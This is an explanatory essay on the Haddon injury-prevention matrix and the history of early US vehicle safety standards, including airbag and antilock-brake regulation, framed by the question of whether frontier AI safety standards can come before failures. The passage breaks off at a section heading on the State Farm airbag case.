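# The Haddon Matrix and Frontier AI Incidents: Can Safety Standards Come Before Failures?

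## What is the Haddon matrix?

The Haddon matrix is a grid for sorting the causes of an injury and the ways to reduce it. Its three rows are the phases before, during and after the damaging event. Its columns are factors: the person at risk, the object or animal that causes the harm, and the surroundings. William Haddon Jr., an American physician who led the federal agency for car safety in the late 1960s, devised it with road crashes in mind. Public health workers have since applied it to house fires, school violence and many other problems.

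The Haddon matrix is relevant to a question lawmakers now face about artificial intelligence (AI). Can they write safety standards before the failures those standards address, or must the failures come first, as many people assume they did with cars? In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

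A general-purpose AI model can do a wide variety of tasks, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier models by capability and sets no fixed threshold for the computing power used in training, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task.

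The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has defined "AI incident". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) applies the term to an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes a company's financial loss. The paper classes a near miss, which could have led to such harm but did not, as an "AI hazard".

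### Energy as the injury agent

The Haddon matrix is based on the idea that injuries follow predictably from particular combinations of human and environmental factors. Baker and Haddon (1974) made this argument in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, where they wrote that injuries are no more unexpected than most diseases. They complained that the word "accident" had filled the subject with folklore because it suggests fate and chance.

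In 1980, the epidemiologists of the American Public Health Association voted advances in the study of injury one of ten landmark achievements in their field, according to *Launching injury epidemiology* (Li and DiMaggio, 2014). Haddon marked the occasion with *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), the fullest statement of the theory. He credited John Gordon, writing in 1949, with first seeing that injuries behave in many respects like infectious diseases. They cluster in outbreaks, vary with the seasons, and differ between town and country and between rich and poor. Haddon went further and held that every known distribution of injuries is highly non-random in time, place and person. He expected statisticians to object that deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian cavalry, a famous data set, fit the formula for random events. He replied that neither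 cavalry nor Prussians exposed to horses were distributed at random.

If injuries resemble infections, something should correspond to the germ. Epidemiologists call this the agent, and define it strictly as the thing whose action is necessary for a specific kind of damage. Gordon misidentified the agent when he named such things as a glass-panelled door and compared the loose board in a home accident to a microbe. People also fall without loose boards and cut themselves without glass doors, so neither can be the necessary cause.

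James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell University, identified energy as the agent of injury in 1961, and Haddon independently reached much the same conclusion three months later. Energy causes injury when it reaches the body in an amount or at a rate the body cannot withstand. Injuries can be classified by the form of energy involved. For example, mechanical energy causes lacerations and most crash injuries, thermal energy causes burns, and electrical energy causes electrocution. Haddon also counted water in a drowning, carbon monoxide and cyanide as injury agents because they interfere with the body's own exchange of energy. Frostbite comes from a lack of heat, which he proposed to call a "negative agent".

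Haddon thought this way of naming injuries did for them what bacteriology had done for fevers. A name such as "*Plasmodium vivax* infection" identifies the necessary cause of an illness, and so a place to intervene, whereas a name such as "infantile paralysis" only describes how an illness looks.

Energy usually reaches people through a carrier. Haddon took two more words from the study of infection to describe these carriers, "vehicle" for an inanimate object that carries the injury agent and "vector" for a living thing that does. A power line is a vehicle of electricity, a hot rivet is a vehicle of heat, and a snake is a vector of its venom. He was impatient with people who confused the carrier with what it carried, and compared them to malaria researchers who could not tell the mosquito from the parasite. The distinction is useful because many preventive measures have to work on the carrier.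 For example, a car manufacturer can pad the dashboard even though no one can eliminate mechanical energy.

The last element is the host, the person who can be harmed. Haemophilia lowers a person's resistance to injury, and physical training can raise it. Hugh De Haven's research on survivable falls had shown in the 1940s that a healthy body's limits are high. Haddon gave the example of an astronaut, whose body takes on a huge amount of mechanical energy at launch and gives it up on return without injury, because the rate of exchange stays below the threshold for damage. The damage therefore depends on the host, the injury agent and the environment together, not on the quantity of energy alone, and changing any of these three elements can change it.

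Haddon also proposed a time limit, defining an injury as damage from an energy exchange that appears within 48 hours. Slower damage is usually called disease. He did not think the distinction mattered much. The same toxic gas causes an "injury" in one large dose and a "disease" in many small ones, and he saw no logical reason why the speed of the damage should determine a problem's priority.

### The three phases and the grid

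The rows of the matrix are successive phases in how damage occurs. *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, which Haddon wrote around the end of 1967, set them out for roads. In the pre-crash phase, drunken driving, tyre blowouts and badly designed highways make a crash more likely. In the crash phase, whether the people inside get hurt, and how badly, depends on factors such as whether the doors burst open and spill them onto the road. In the post-crash phase, poor emergency care lowers the survivors' chances. Each cause in each phase has a corresponding countermeasure.

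Outside road safety, the labels are pre-event, event and post-event. Baker and Haddon used polio to show that the same phases apply to disease. Before the vaccine, parents kept children away from swimming pools during epidemics, a pre-event measure that reduced contact with the virus. Vaccination works in the event phase, because the virus may still reach the child but no longer causes paralysis. Treatment and rehabilitation are post-event measures.

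A measure's row depends on when it takes effect, not when someone installs it. A smoke detector is an event-phase measure, even if a builder fits it years before any fire, because it works while the house is burning. A cigarette that puts itself out before it can light the sofa is a pre-event measure. The user also has to decide what "the event" is. In a house fire, it could be the moment the cigarette drops, the sofa catches, or smoke overcomes a child, and each choice moves some measures to a different row. There is no correct answer, but the user has to pick one and keep to it.

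The earliest of his own papers that Haddon cited on the matrix was *The changing approach to the epidemiology, prevention, and amelioration of trauma* (1968). By 1980 he was describing "a family of matrices" that users could vary to suit their purposes. The simplest has three columns: human, vehicle (or vector) and environment. Users often split the environment into physical and sociocultural columns, making four. The middle column is the vehicle, although the theory behind the matrix puts energy in that place. Later versions often label the column "agent/vehicle", which blurs Haddon's careful distinction between energy, the agent, and the vehicle that carries it.

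Haddon's worked example in 1980 was an industrial machine that can catch and crush a worker. He numbered the cells of the matrix and gave one measure for each.

| Phase | Human (the worker) | Vehicle (the machine) | Environment (the workplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | 1. Improve workers' avoidance of injury | 2. Shield the moving parts | 3. Provide better supervision |
| Event | 4. Do not hire workers with low injury thresholds | 5. Fit an automatic shutoff and alarm that act if the machine catches a worker | 6. Install alarms for other people to set off |
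| Post-event | 7. Teach workers how to respond when injured | 8. Fit an emergency release to free a trapped hand | 9. Provide emergency care, later treatment and rehabilitation |
| Results | 10. Damage to people | 11. Damage to equipment | 12. Damage to the surroundings and to society |

The top row covers ways to keep the worker from touching the moving parts, through the worker's own care, a shield on the machine, or a supervisor who watches how people work. The middle row covers the moment of contact, when the machine may stop itself (cell 5) or a colleague may raise the alarm (cell 6). In the bottom row, the machine is already off but the hand is still inside it, so what helps is a release mechanism, a worker who knows what to do, and a hospital. The results row records the harm and its costs, and a thirteenth entry adds them up. Haddon suggested drawing arrows between cells to show interactions,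 such as the one between the worker's body and the machine.

The measure in cell 4 applies at hiring, long before any injury, yet Haddon put it in the event row, presumably because a low injury threshold only matters once energy is reaching the body. Many readers will dislike the measure because it protects frail people by denying them work, but a filled cell only means that an option exists, not that anyone should take it.

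Once the matrix is filled in, a planner can use it to see where money has been spent, what research supports each measure, and which measures deserve priority. Empty cells also help the planner find gaps. If a factory has spent its whole safety budget on training, for example, the left-hand column will have many entries and the middle column will have none.

### Passive and active measures

*A life course approach to injury prevention* gives a matrix for car crashes in which the seat belt appears twice in the event row. The presence of a belt is listed under the vehicle, and its use is listed under the person. The belt protects the driver only if the maker installs it and the driver fastens it.

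Haddon introduced the terms "active" and "passive" for protective measures in the early 1960s. An active measure requires a good deal of action from the people it protects, while a passive measure requires none. Most measures fall somewhere between the two. In Baker and Haddon's example, a city that purifies its drinking water protects everyone passively, while a city that tells people to boil their water relies on every household to do so every day. In cars, airbags are passive and ordinary seat belts are active.

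Haddon gave passive measures priority because of their record in public health. He and James Goddard wrote in 1962 that agencies had consistently found measures work much better when they do not depend on the public's continued cooperation. Control of electrical injuries is almost entirely passive, relying on insulation, fuses, circuit breakers and wires placed out of reach, and few people would replace these with a campaign urging care around bare wires. Baker and Haddon also described a trial of the opposite approach. In a town with two separate television cables, researchers showed viewers on one of them professionally made messages urging them to wear seat belts. The messages ran many times, but belt use did not rise. A national version of the campaign would have cost about seven million dollars.

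Haddon wrote that measures aimed at individuals had a place if they passed the same test as everything else, which was how far they reduced the total harm. One failed campaign does not show that persuasion never works, and he did not claim that it did. He gave priority to *proven* passive measures. A device that needs no cooperation from anyone can still fail, and his rule does not favor one whose effect nobody has yet established. That qualification matters a good deal for any standard set before there is evidence from use.

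The distinction is also political, because people who use it have to ask who should do what. Haddon accused car manufacturers of stressing the driver's responsibility to avoid their own. He was hardly neutral. He had run the regulator, and by 1980 he was president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, during a long fight over automatic crash protection. Still, the point about blame does not depend on who was right in that fight. If a driver pulls out in front of a car hidden behind a building, people can call it human error, or they can recognize that the building blocked the driver's view. Baker and Haddon thought the habit of looking for someone to blame kept people from seeing that changes to the road or the car could have prevented many crashes.

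### The ten strategies

From 1962 Haddon worked on another tool, which he came to consider "in many respects more satisfactory" than the matrix. The grid tells a planner where and when to look for a measure. The newer list gives the kinds of thing one can do about a hazard, running roughly from its creation to the repair of its damage. The 1970 version, in a short paper with the title "On the Escape of Tigers", dealt with energy. By 1980 he had reworked it to cover hazards of all kinds:

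1. Prevent the creation of the hazard. *Example:* do not produce plutonium.
2. Reduce the amount of the hazard. *Example:* put less lead in paint.
3. Prevent the release of a hazard that already exists. *Example:* bolt or timber the roof of a mine.
4. Change the rate of release, or its distribution in space. *Example:* use control rods in a nuclear reactor.
5. Separate the hazard from what needs protection, in time or space. *Example:* build a walkway over the danger.
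6. Put a material barrier between them. *Example:* fit childproof caps on containers of poison.
7. Modify the basic qualities of the hazard. *Example:* set the slats of a crib too close together to strangle a child.
8. Make what needs protection more resistant. *Example:* immunise people.
9. Begin to counter the damage already done. *Example:* dig out trapped miners.
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate. *Example:* rebuild after an earthquake.

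Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, observe that most of these strategies change the surroundings and require no action from individuals, so they can protect whole populations, including people who lack the knowledge or will to protect themselves. They find the first strategy especially useful because it makes people question hazards they had taken for granted. For example, a society worried about lead paint on toys can stop making those toys as well as teach parents to check labels.

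Haddon claimed that his 1980 list covered literally every measure available against any environmental hazard, and his hazards included oil spills, weapons, and even "whalers and regimes that may, or do, wage war". He also said the list was not limited to necessary and specific agents, so people can use the strategies on a problem where nothing plays the part that energy plays in a crash. But a list that includes every possible measure cannot be wrong about any of them, and it does not show which will work.

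### Choosing among the cells

Filling in a matrix usually produces too many options, and Baker and Haddon gave advice on choosing among them. They rejected the saying that a measure is worth it if it saves just one life, because the same money might save several lives elsewhere. They also warned against choosing a remedy because it targets the biggest cause. Even if psychological factors set off a great many crashes, screening drivers' psychology may not be a good use of effort. A guardrail or an airbag protects people whether the crash began with a drunk driver, a burst tyre or an icy road.

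In 1998 Carol Runyan, an injury researcher at the University of North Carolina, turned this sort of judgement into a third dimension of the matrix. Behind each cell she placed a set of criteria, which users can add to or cut:

- **Effectiveness:** how well the measure works in practice, with estimates from similar measures where nobody has tested this one.
- **Cost:** what the measure costs and who pays, set against the cost of doing nothing.
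- **Freedom:** whose liberty it limits, whether a motorcyclist's under a helmet law or a clothing maker's under a fire-safety rule.
- **Equity:** whether it treats everyone alike, as childproof packaging does, or gives more help to those at greater risk.
- **Stigma:** whether it marks people out, for instance by making a child declare a low family income to get a free bicycle helmet.
- **Preferences:** whether the people affected want it, since they may not comply with something they oppose.
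- **Feasibility:** whether the technology exists, the politics allow it, and the responsible body has the means to carry it out.

Runyan's example was a town with many deaths from cigarette fires. The town could pay firefighters to install free smoke detectors in homes whose residents prove with tax records that they are poor, or the government could require manufacturers to make cigarettes that put themselves out. The detectors direct help to poorer households, but they cost taxpayers money and put residents through the embarrassment of documenting their poverty. The cigarette rule avoids that embarrassment and requires no action from smokers, but it restricts manufacturers' freedom. Planners can weight each criterion, score both options on it, and add up the weighted scores, or they can compare the options in words. Runyan wanted feasibility left until last, because people who raise it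 early tend to rule out ideas that public demand might later make possible.

The result is only as good as the weights, which depend on the values of the people who choose them. The scores can also be unreliable. Runyan accepted that planners must forecast the effects of an untried measure or make an educated guess, but she did not think this a reason to leave such measures out.

In 1980 Haddon gave two warnings about both the matrices and his ten strategies. First, he offered them as aids to thinking, teaching and comparing programmes, not as a formula for specific cases, each of which needs a decision on its own merits. Second, he wrote that the analysis "is not per se a means for choosing policy". People decide outside the matrix whether to reduce workplace injuries, for example, and can then use it to identify, consider and choose among the means of doing so.

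Haddon also warned that reducing damage, the focus of the analysis, is a substantially different matter from explaining it. Reductions "can often be achieved without exhaustive knowledge of their exact causes". Pasteurisation and water purification control disease even when nobody knows which microbes would otherwise have reached the public. Officials can evacuate people near a burning chemical plant before anyone has identified the chemicals in the smoke. A guard on a machine works regardless of why people put their hands there.

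These examples are encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate a technology that its makers do not fully understand, but they all involve familiar dangers whose mechanisms were not known in detail. People knew that milk and water could make them ill, and officials who order an evacuation know what smoke from burning chemicals can do, even if this particular fire has not yet hurt anyone. Haddon gave no example of a measure against a kind of harm that nobody had ever seen.

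## Did the first car safety standards follow crashes?

Congress ordered national car safety standards in 1966, after cars had been killing Americans for more than sixty years. How far the standards had to wait for those deaths depends on what it means to act "before" a failure. A government can set a standard before a technology has hurt anyone. It can also set one after the technology has hurt people but before anyone has recorded the particular failure that the standard addresses. Or it can respond to a well-known failure by requiring a remedy that has no record in ordinary use.

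A rule requiring cars to have a backup brake circuit could come before the first road death, before the first recorded crash from a burst brake line, or before enough cars with backup circuits are on the road to show whether they help. If a government set a rule before one of these points, that is little evidence that it could do so before the others.

### The deaths and the law

By 1900 it was already too late to set car safety standards before any harm occurred. In 1896 the magazine *Horseless Age* promised that motor vehicles would end the "frightful accidents" caused by bolting horses. Three years later a car killed a businessman near Central Park in New York, the first known death of its kind in the country. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a University of Michigan study for the regulator, describes both the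 promise and the death. The National Safety Council estimated that crashes in 1965 caused 49,000 deaths and $8.5 billion in damage, lost wages and medical bills, as cited in a University of Delaware history of the legislation.

Carmakers blamed crashes on drivers and roads. They argued, in Bunch and Kubacki's reconstruction, that careful drivers would rarely crash, so a manufacturer only had to build a car that was safe in normal operation. The public and the courts accepted this for decades. The argument leaves an empty cell in Haddon's matrix, the one for the vehicle during the crash. Some doctors who saw the resulting injuries began to call for cars that would injure people less in the crashes that were bound to happen.

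The consumer activist Ralph Nader drew wide public attention to car safety in November 1965 with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of putting style ahead of safety for profit. On 10 February 1966 he testified before Senator Abraham Ribicoff. According to the Federal Highway Administration's history of the hearings, he said a civilised society should want to protect "even the nut behind the wheel" from dying for a moment's carelessness. In March, President Johnson sent Congress a bill that would have let the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to set standards. Ribicoff wanted to require standards, and the Senate Commerce Committee added deadlines despite the industry's opposition. The Senate passed its bill 76–0, the House passed its own 371–0, and Johnson signed the law on 9 September.

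So the law followed mass death, and a good deal of it. That does not settle where the standards themselves came from.

### What Congress required

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required every standard to be "practicable", to "meet the need for motor vehicle safety" and to be "stated in objective terms". A practicable standard is one manufacturers can meet. An objective standard gives a measurable criterion, so a company and an inspector who test the same car should get the same result. The Act also defined a standard as a minimum for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. A performance standard sets a result to achieve in a defined test and leaves the design to the manufacturer.

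None of these tests requires a record of crashes. Congress referred to "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury when accidents happen, which covers the first two rows of Haddon's matrix. The Secretary had to consider "relevant available motor vehicle safety data", which the Act expressly said included the results of research and testing, so a laboratory finding could support a standard.

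Section 103(h) was more restrictive about the first standards. It required the Secretary to issue initial standards "based upon existing safety standards" by 31 January 1967, 144 days after Johnson signed the Act, and new and revised ones a year later. On 3 December, Haddon's new agency, then part of the Department of Commerce, proposed 23 standards in the Federal Register (1966), the government's daily journal of rules and notices. It took comments for a month and issued the final order on the day of the deadline.

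The order appeared in the Federal Register (1967) three days later and shows signs of haste. Officials did not discuss the comments on individual standards because of "considerations of time", and they made one set of findings for all the standards, that each was practicable, met the need for safety, and would contribute substantially to reducing deaths and injuries. The order lists 19 standards. Two on tyres, one on padding inside the car and one on head restraints had been dropped since December. Ford wrote to Haddon that it supported the Act's purpose, but that manufacturers could not make many of the changes in the time allowed. The content of the standards had to exist already, because nobody could have begun a research programme in September and had a standard from it by January.

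### Where the standards came from

Bunch and Kubacki traced the origin of each early standard. For the 19 in the January order, their findings come to this:

| Origin | Standards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing standards, in one case combined with an engineering society's | 13 | Brakes, steering columns, door latches |
| Society of Automotive Engineers | 2 | Windscreen defrosting, brake hoses |
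| American Standards Association | 1 | Safety glass |
| Earlier Department of Commerce rules | 1 | Seat belt assemblies |
| Carmakers' current practice | 1 | Installation of seat belts |
| No supporting research | 1 | Wheel nuts, wheel discs and hub caps |

The purchasing standards came from the General Services Administration, which buys cars for the federal government. Congress had required safety equipment on those cars after hearings that began in 1956, and the agency wrote its specifications in 1964. The government was acting as a large customer, and a manufacturer that disliked the terms could decline the sale. The 1966 Act turned many of the same terms into conditions for selling a car to anyone. For example, Haddon's agency, which later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traced a clause of the initial standard on car interiors to a text the government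 had published in July 1966, about eight weeks before the Act became law. NHTSA gave this account in its reply to a July 1972 inquiry.

The seat belt standard moved from engineers to law even faster. On 19 November 1964 the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body, approved a new version of its belt standard. Thirteen days later the Secretary of Commerce signed *Standards for Seat Belts for Use in Motor Vehicles* (Federal Register, 1964), which he described as "essentially the same" as the Society's. The rule applied to belts that companies sold and did not oblige anyone to install them. Lap belt webbing had to hold 6,000 pounds before breaking. It also had to keep at least 75 percent of its strength after abrasion, 60 percent after exposure to carbon-arc light, and 85 percent after exposure to micro-organisms. A technician can run all of these tests without a car or a crash.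 After a revision in August 1966, the rule became Standard 209.

The steering column standard followed a longer period of research and development. In a frontal crash, the column could move back and impale the driver, and the driver could also be thrown forward onto the wheel. Studies at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had identified an energy-absorbing column as one of the improvements likely to prevent the most deaths and injuries. Manufacturers, chiefly the Saginaw division of General Motors, then worked on the idea for more than eight years. By the time the government considered Standard 203, all General Motors cars and some Chryslers already had columns that met it. Bunch and Kubacki report that the industry budgeted hardly anything for safety research before 1966, so the steering column probably received more research than most safety features.

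A rule based on existing practice tends to require what existing products can already do. The December draft of Standard 203 limited the force on a dummy torso's chest to 1,800 pounds when the torso hit the steering wheel at 15 miles per hour. The final standard allowed 2,500 pounds. In 1970 the agency proposed raising the test speed to 20 miles per hour and lowering the permitted force. Every manufacturer objected, partly because no data showed a need for the change, they argued, and the agency dropped the proposal. The government had adopted the original limit in a few months with almost no published reasoning, but it could not tighten the limit without evidence it lacked.

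The draft brake standard came closest to a rule that an engineer could write from a diagram. It required that the brakes not fail completely if any one pressurised part burst, and that after a loss of pressure in one section the rest supply at least 40 percent of the required braking. A red light on the instrument panel had to warn the driver. Basic hydraulics shows that a single leak can drain all the pressure from a single circuit, and the requirement works whether the cause is rust, a flying stone or poor assembly. But leaking brakes were already a known problem in 1966, so the standard did not come before the failure.

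The rule on wheel nuts and hub caps had the weakest basis. Arch Doty, whom Bunch and Kubacki interviewed, said officials wrote it "on a whim" and never analysed the need for it. Doty was not a neutral witness, since he had monitored safety standards for the manufacturers' association until he retired in 1977. He also supplied the study's estimates of what the industry thought of each rule. His complaint is still a fair warning about standards based on neither a known injury nor a test of the remedy.

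### What a body can survive

Engineers who want to make a crash survivable need to know how much force a person can take. Much of the early evidence came from people who had fallen from great heights.

Hugh De Haven investigated air crashes with the Royal Air Force in the First World War. In the 1930s he dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet up and collected newspaper reports of people who had survived long falls. His 1942 paper analysed eight falls, from 50 to 150 feet. *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care* (Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues) credits him with showing that injury depends on the type of force and how it is distributed across the body. Engineers later applied this knowledge to seat belts, padded dashboards and crumple zones.

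When a falling body stops evenly, its average deceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), is the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance, ignoring air resistance. Someone who falls 100 feet and sinks two feet into soft earth undergoes about 50 g. On a surface that gives only two inches, the figure is 600 g. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour has the speed of an object that has fallen 30 feet. If its driver stops over one inch, against a rigid steering-wheel hub, the average is 360 g. A seat belt and a collapsing steering column that spread the stop over a foot reduce it to 30 g. Designers can therefore reduce the deceleration at a given crash speed by increasing the stopping distance.

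John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, studied the question in the late 1940s and early 1950s by strapping volunteers, very often himself, into rocket sleds that stopped abruptly. On his last sled ride, in December 1954, he went from more than 600 miles per hour to a standstill in under two seconds and survived a peak of over 40 g. Such tests showed what a healthy, well-restrained person could bear, but experimenters could not deliberately cause volunteers serious injury. Snyder (1963) therefore returned to falls in *Human survivability of extreme impacts in free fall*, compiling case histories of 137 survivors, aged from 18 months to 91 years, who had fallen as far as 275 feet and landed at up to 79 miles per hour.

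These people had been hurt, some of them in suicide attempts or attempted murders, so the knowledge still followed harm, though of a different kind from car crashes. It applied to cars because the injury agent, mechanical energy, is the same.

Laboratory tests allowed regulators to turn this knowledge into enforceable rules. The December notice cited three procedures published by the Society of Automotive Engineers, for driving a car into a barrier (1963), striking an instrument panel with a dummy head (1965) and striking a steering wheel with a dummy torso (1966). In the draft rule on interiors, a 15-pound head form hit the instrument panel at 15 miles per hour, and its deceleration could not exceed 80 g for a millisecond or more. By the same arithmetic, a panel has to give by about an inch to meet that limit.

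A dummy test is only as reliable as the knowledge of the human body behind it, and manufacturers cited gaps in that knowledge when it helped their case. When the agency proposed in late 1967 to add limits on chest pressure and on how fast the force could build up, Chrysler replied that it should wait until "more human tolerance data are firmly established". Volkswagen doubted that anyone could measure the pressure accurately. The agency dropped that proposal too.

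### The national data came later

The federal government had no national census of fatal crashes when it issued these standards. NHTSA's Fatality Analysis Reporting System began in 1975, eight years after the January order. It covers every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days, and NHTSA created it partly to evaluate the vehicle standards already in force.

In 1967, regulators had yearly death totals, and the Cornell researchers must have studied some injuries to rank steering columns by the injuries they caused. But regulators had no national file in which to check how often a given part hurt people, or whether fewer drivers died in cars with the new columns. A device's use on General Motors cars showed that a factory could build it at an acceptable price, but not that it saved lives.

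The car standards therefore give only limited support to people who want rules before failures happen. Drivers had been dying on steering columns and being thrown out of open doors for years, so very little in the first standards anticipated a failure that had not already been recorded. Officials lacked a detailed national record of those failures, but they could write standards without one because engineers already had tests and, in many cases, working parts.

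*From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) describes the 1966 agency as having the power to force new technology on an industry that believed safety did not sell. Most of the first standards forced little new technology, though Congress had hoped for more. They extended to every new car what government buyers already demanded or some manufacturers already fitted. Requiring a device that had barely been used on the road was harder, and when the agency tried, the manufacturers sued.

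## What happened when the regulator required devices not yet proven on the road?

In July 1969 NHTSA announced that it wanted inflatable restraints in new cars by January 1972, although no manufacturer yet sold a car with them. A year later it proposed stopping distances for heavy trucks that most manufacturers said they could meet only with antilock brakes, a device then found mainly on aircraft. Opponents challenged both rules in court. Mashaw and Harfst count ten court decisions on NHTSA's rules between 1968 and 1978. The agency lost six, including these two, though for quite different reasons in each.

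### Passive restraints and the test dummy

NHTSA's first standards had put seat belts in every new car, but most people didn't wear them. Around 1970, only 20 to 30 percent of occupants wore a lap belt, and 1 to 5 percent wore lap and shoulder belts together. Airbags promised passive protection, which requires no action from the occupant. When a sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash, gas fills a large bag in front of the occupant, and the bag then deflates, all in less than half a second.

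The rule was a performance standard that limited the forces on test dummies. It did not name airbags, although the manufacturers said only an airbag could pass. From January 1972 manufacturers could comply with belts and a warning signal. From August 1973 they could choose between passive protection and belts with an ignition interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the people in front have buckled up. From August 1975 every seat needed passive protection in a 30 mph head-on or angled crash into a fixed barrier, a 20 mph side impact, and a rollover.

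Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers asked a federal appeals court to set the rule aside. They argued that the 1966 Act let NHTSA require only devices that were ready to install. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The judges noted that a House committee had refused to tie the standards to the industry's own pace of innovation. NHTSA could therefore require technology that did not yet exist, as long as it did not demand the impossible or drive a manufacturer out of business. If a device still needed work as the deadline approached, the agency would have to reconsider the timetable.

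The judges also let NHTSA prefer airbags to belts, even though belts had a much better record. A Swedish study of more than 28,000 crashes had found no deaths below 60 mph among people wearing both lap and shoulder belts. Airbags had no comparable evidence from the road, and the judges did not require any in what was the most important early ruling on untried technology.

The court sided with the manufacturers on the test dummy, finding its specification too loose to meet the Act's requirement of objectivity. NHTSA had borrowed the specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers, and it allowed the neck to be stiff, flexible or anything in between. Two dummies that met the specification could record different forces on the head in the same crash. The Society's subcommittee regarded the document as a guide for research, and NHTSA defended it only as the best available. The majority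 held that the government could require manufacturers to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time. Judge William Miller dissented. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that the companies could refine the test while they developed the device.

A regulator can fix a bad test much faster than it can collect years of crash data. NHTSA proposed a better dummy, developed by General Motors and a research firm, in April 1973 and adopted it on 1 August, eight months after the ruling. But the court had also told it to postpone the passive restraint deadline until a reasonable time after it had a new test, and the delay had a cost. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation, describes how General Motors cut its plans. It had intended to build 100,000 cars with airbags for the 1974 model year and a million for 1975.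 Citing the late test specification, it reduced these figures to 50,000 and 100,000. (Albaum makes no claim to neutrality. He had been an officer of an insurance company that supported airbag requirements, and Haddon's old institute published the book.)

General Motors suggested that NHTSA wait for the crash record of these cars before requiring anything. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, doubted that there would be enough crashes to learn from, and a rough calculation supports that doubt. In 1966, about 4.6 vehicle occupants died for every 100 million miles of driving. At that rate, 50,000 cars each driven 10,000 miles a year would have about 23 deaths annually. If airbags prevented a fifth of these, they would save about five lives a year, which is no larger than the ordinary variation from year to year. A trial on this scale could reveal that a device often broke down, but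 it could not quickly show how many lives the device saved.

### The ignition interlock

The 1972 ruling delayed passive restraints but still allowed manufacturers to comply by using the interlock. NHTSA had never been keen on the device. In 1971 the agency had decided that a system that forces people to act does not count as passive. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, championed the interlock, and NHTSA added it to the proposed rule that October, after President Nixon met Ford officials. General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat later petitioned NHTSA to drop it because they feared that unreliable interlocks would anger their customers. NHTSA replied that these fears were speculative and that quality control was the manufacturers' job.

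Interlocks appeared on 1974 models. Drivers hated them, and Congress received many complaints. Supporters estimated that the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but in October 1974 Congress banned any standard that required it, along with any seat belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Congress also gave itself a veto over some future safety standards, a kind of power the Supreme Court later ruled unconstitutional.

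The interlock had stronger evidence behind it than the airbag did, because it only had to get people to wear belts that were already known to work. It failed on two criteria that Runyan later listed, freedom and preferences. Crash tests could not have revealed this problem, although the four manufacturers that petitioned against the interlock largely anticipated it.

### Antilock brakes on trucks

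NHTSA's 1970 proposal for heavy vehicles required a truck travelling at 60 mph to stop within 217 feet on a dry road, without leaving a twelve-foot lane or locking its wheels for more than a moment. Trucks needed stronger front brakes to stop in that distance and an antilock system to prevent skidding. A small computer on each axle detected when a wheel was about to lock and briefly released the brake. NHTSA considered the requirements well within the state of the art, since antilock devices already worked on aircraft and some cars, and some trucks could easily stop within the required distance.

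The trouble began when manufacturers started mass-producing antilock systems. One manufacturer told NHTSA that it had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. Radio interference made some systems fail without warning. Some warning lights stayed off when the antilock system had failed, and others kept flashing until the driver disconnected them. Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses as they were delivered. NHTSA relaxed the required stopping distance to 245 feet, then 258, 277 and finally 293, but it refused to postpone the truck rule again, and the rule took effect in March 1975.

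Paccar, which made Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, and two trade associations sued. In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit agreed that trucks needed better brakes and that NHTSA had pursued a reasonable goal. But the judges had seen spot checks of vehicles in service. A haulage company had found 65 percent of the antilock units on its trailers malfunctioning, and 48 percent in a later survey. General Motors had reported a failure rate of 59 percent. The samples were small, but when an antilock unit failed, the powerful new front brakes could make a truck swerve or jackknife, so the truck might be more dangerous than an old one. NHTSA had tested three tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975 and had done no compliance testing since the rule took effect.

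The court threw out the required stopping distances from 60 mph and ruled that NHTSA needed "more probative and convincing data" from antilock vehicles in use before it could enforce such a requirement. The rest of the standard stood, as NHTSA explained in a letter to a trailer manufacturer (Levin, 1978, *FMVSS Interpretation*).

Mashaw and Harfst say the decision left the agency in an "evidentiary black hole". It could not require an expensive device until enough trucks had used it, but manufacturers would not fit the device unless required to. Later events support their account. One American supplier's output fell from about 180,000 antilock units a year before the ruling to about 500 by 1984. The evidence eventually came from abroad. By 1991 NHTSA could cite 1.5 million units in Europe and 900,000 in Australia, which manufacturers described as generally reliable. It issued a new antilock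 rule in 1995, and in 2009 it cut the maximum stopping distance for most tractor-trailers to 250 feet, close to the figure it had chosen in 1971.

Their account is less fair to the judges. By the time the court decided the case, the rule had been in force for three years and the devices had performed badly on the road. The court objected mainly that the agency had heard repeated reports of failure and hardly investigated them. NHTSA could have tested a few hundred trucks in ordinary service before it made the rule binding. That trial would have been far too small to measure lives saved, but it would have revealed a failure rate near one half within weeks.

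### *State Farm* and the airbag mandate

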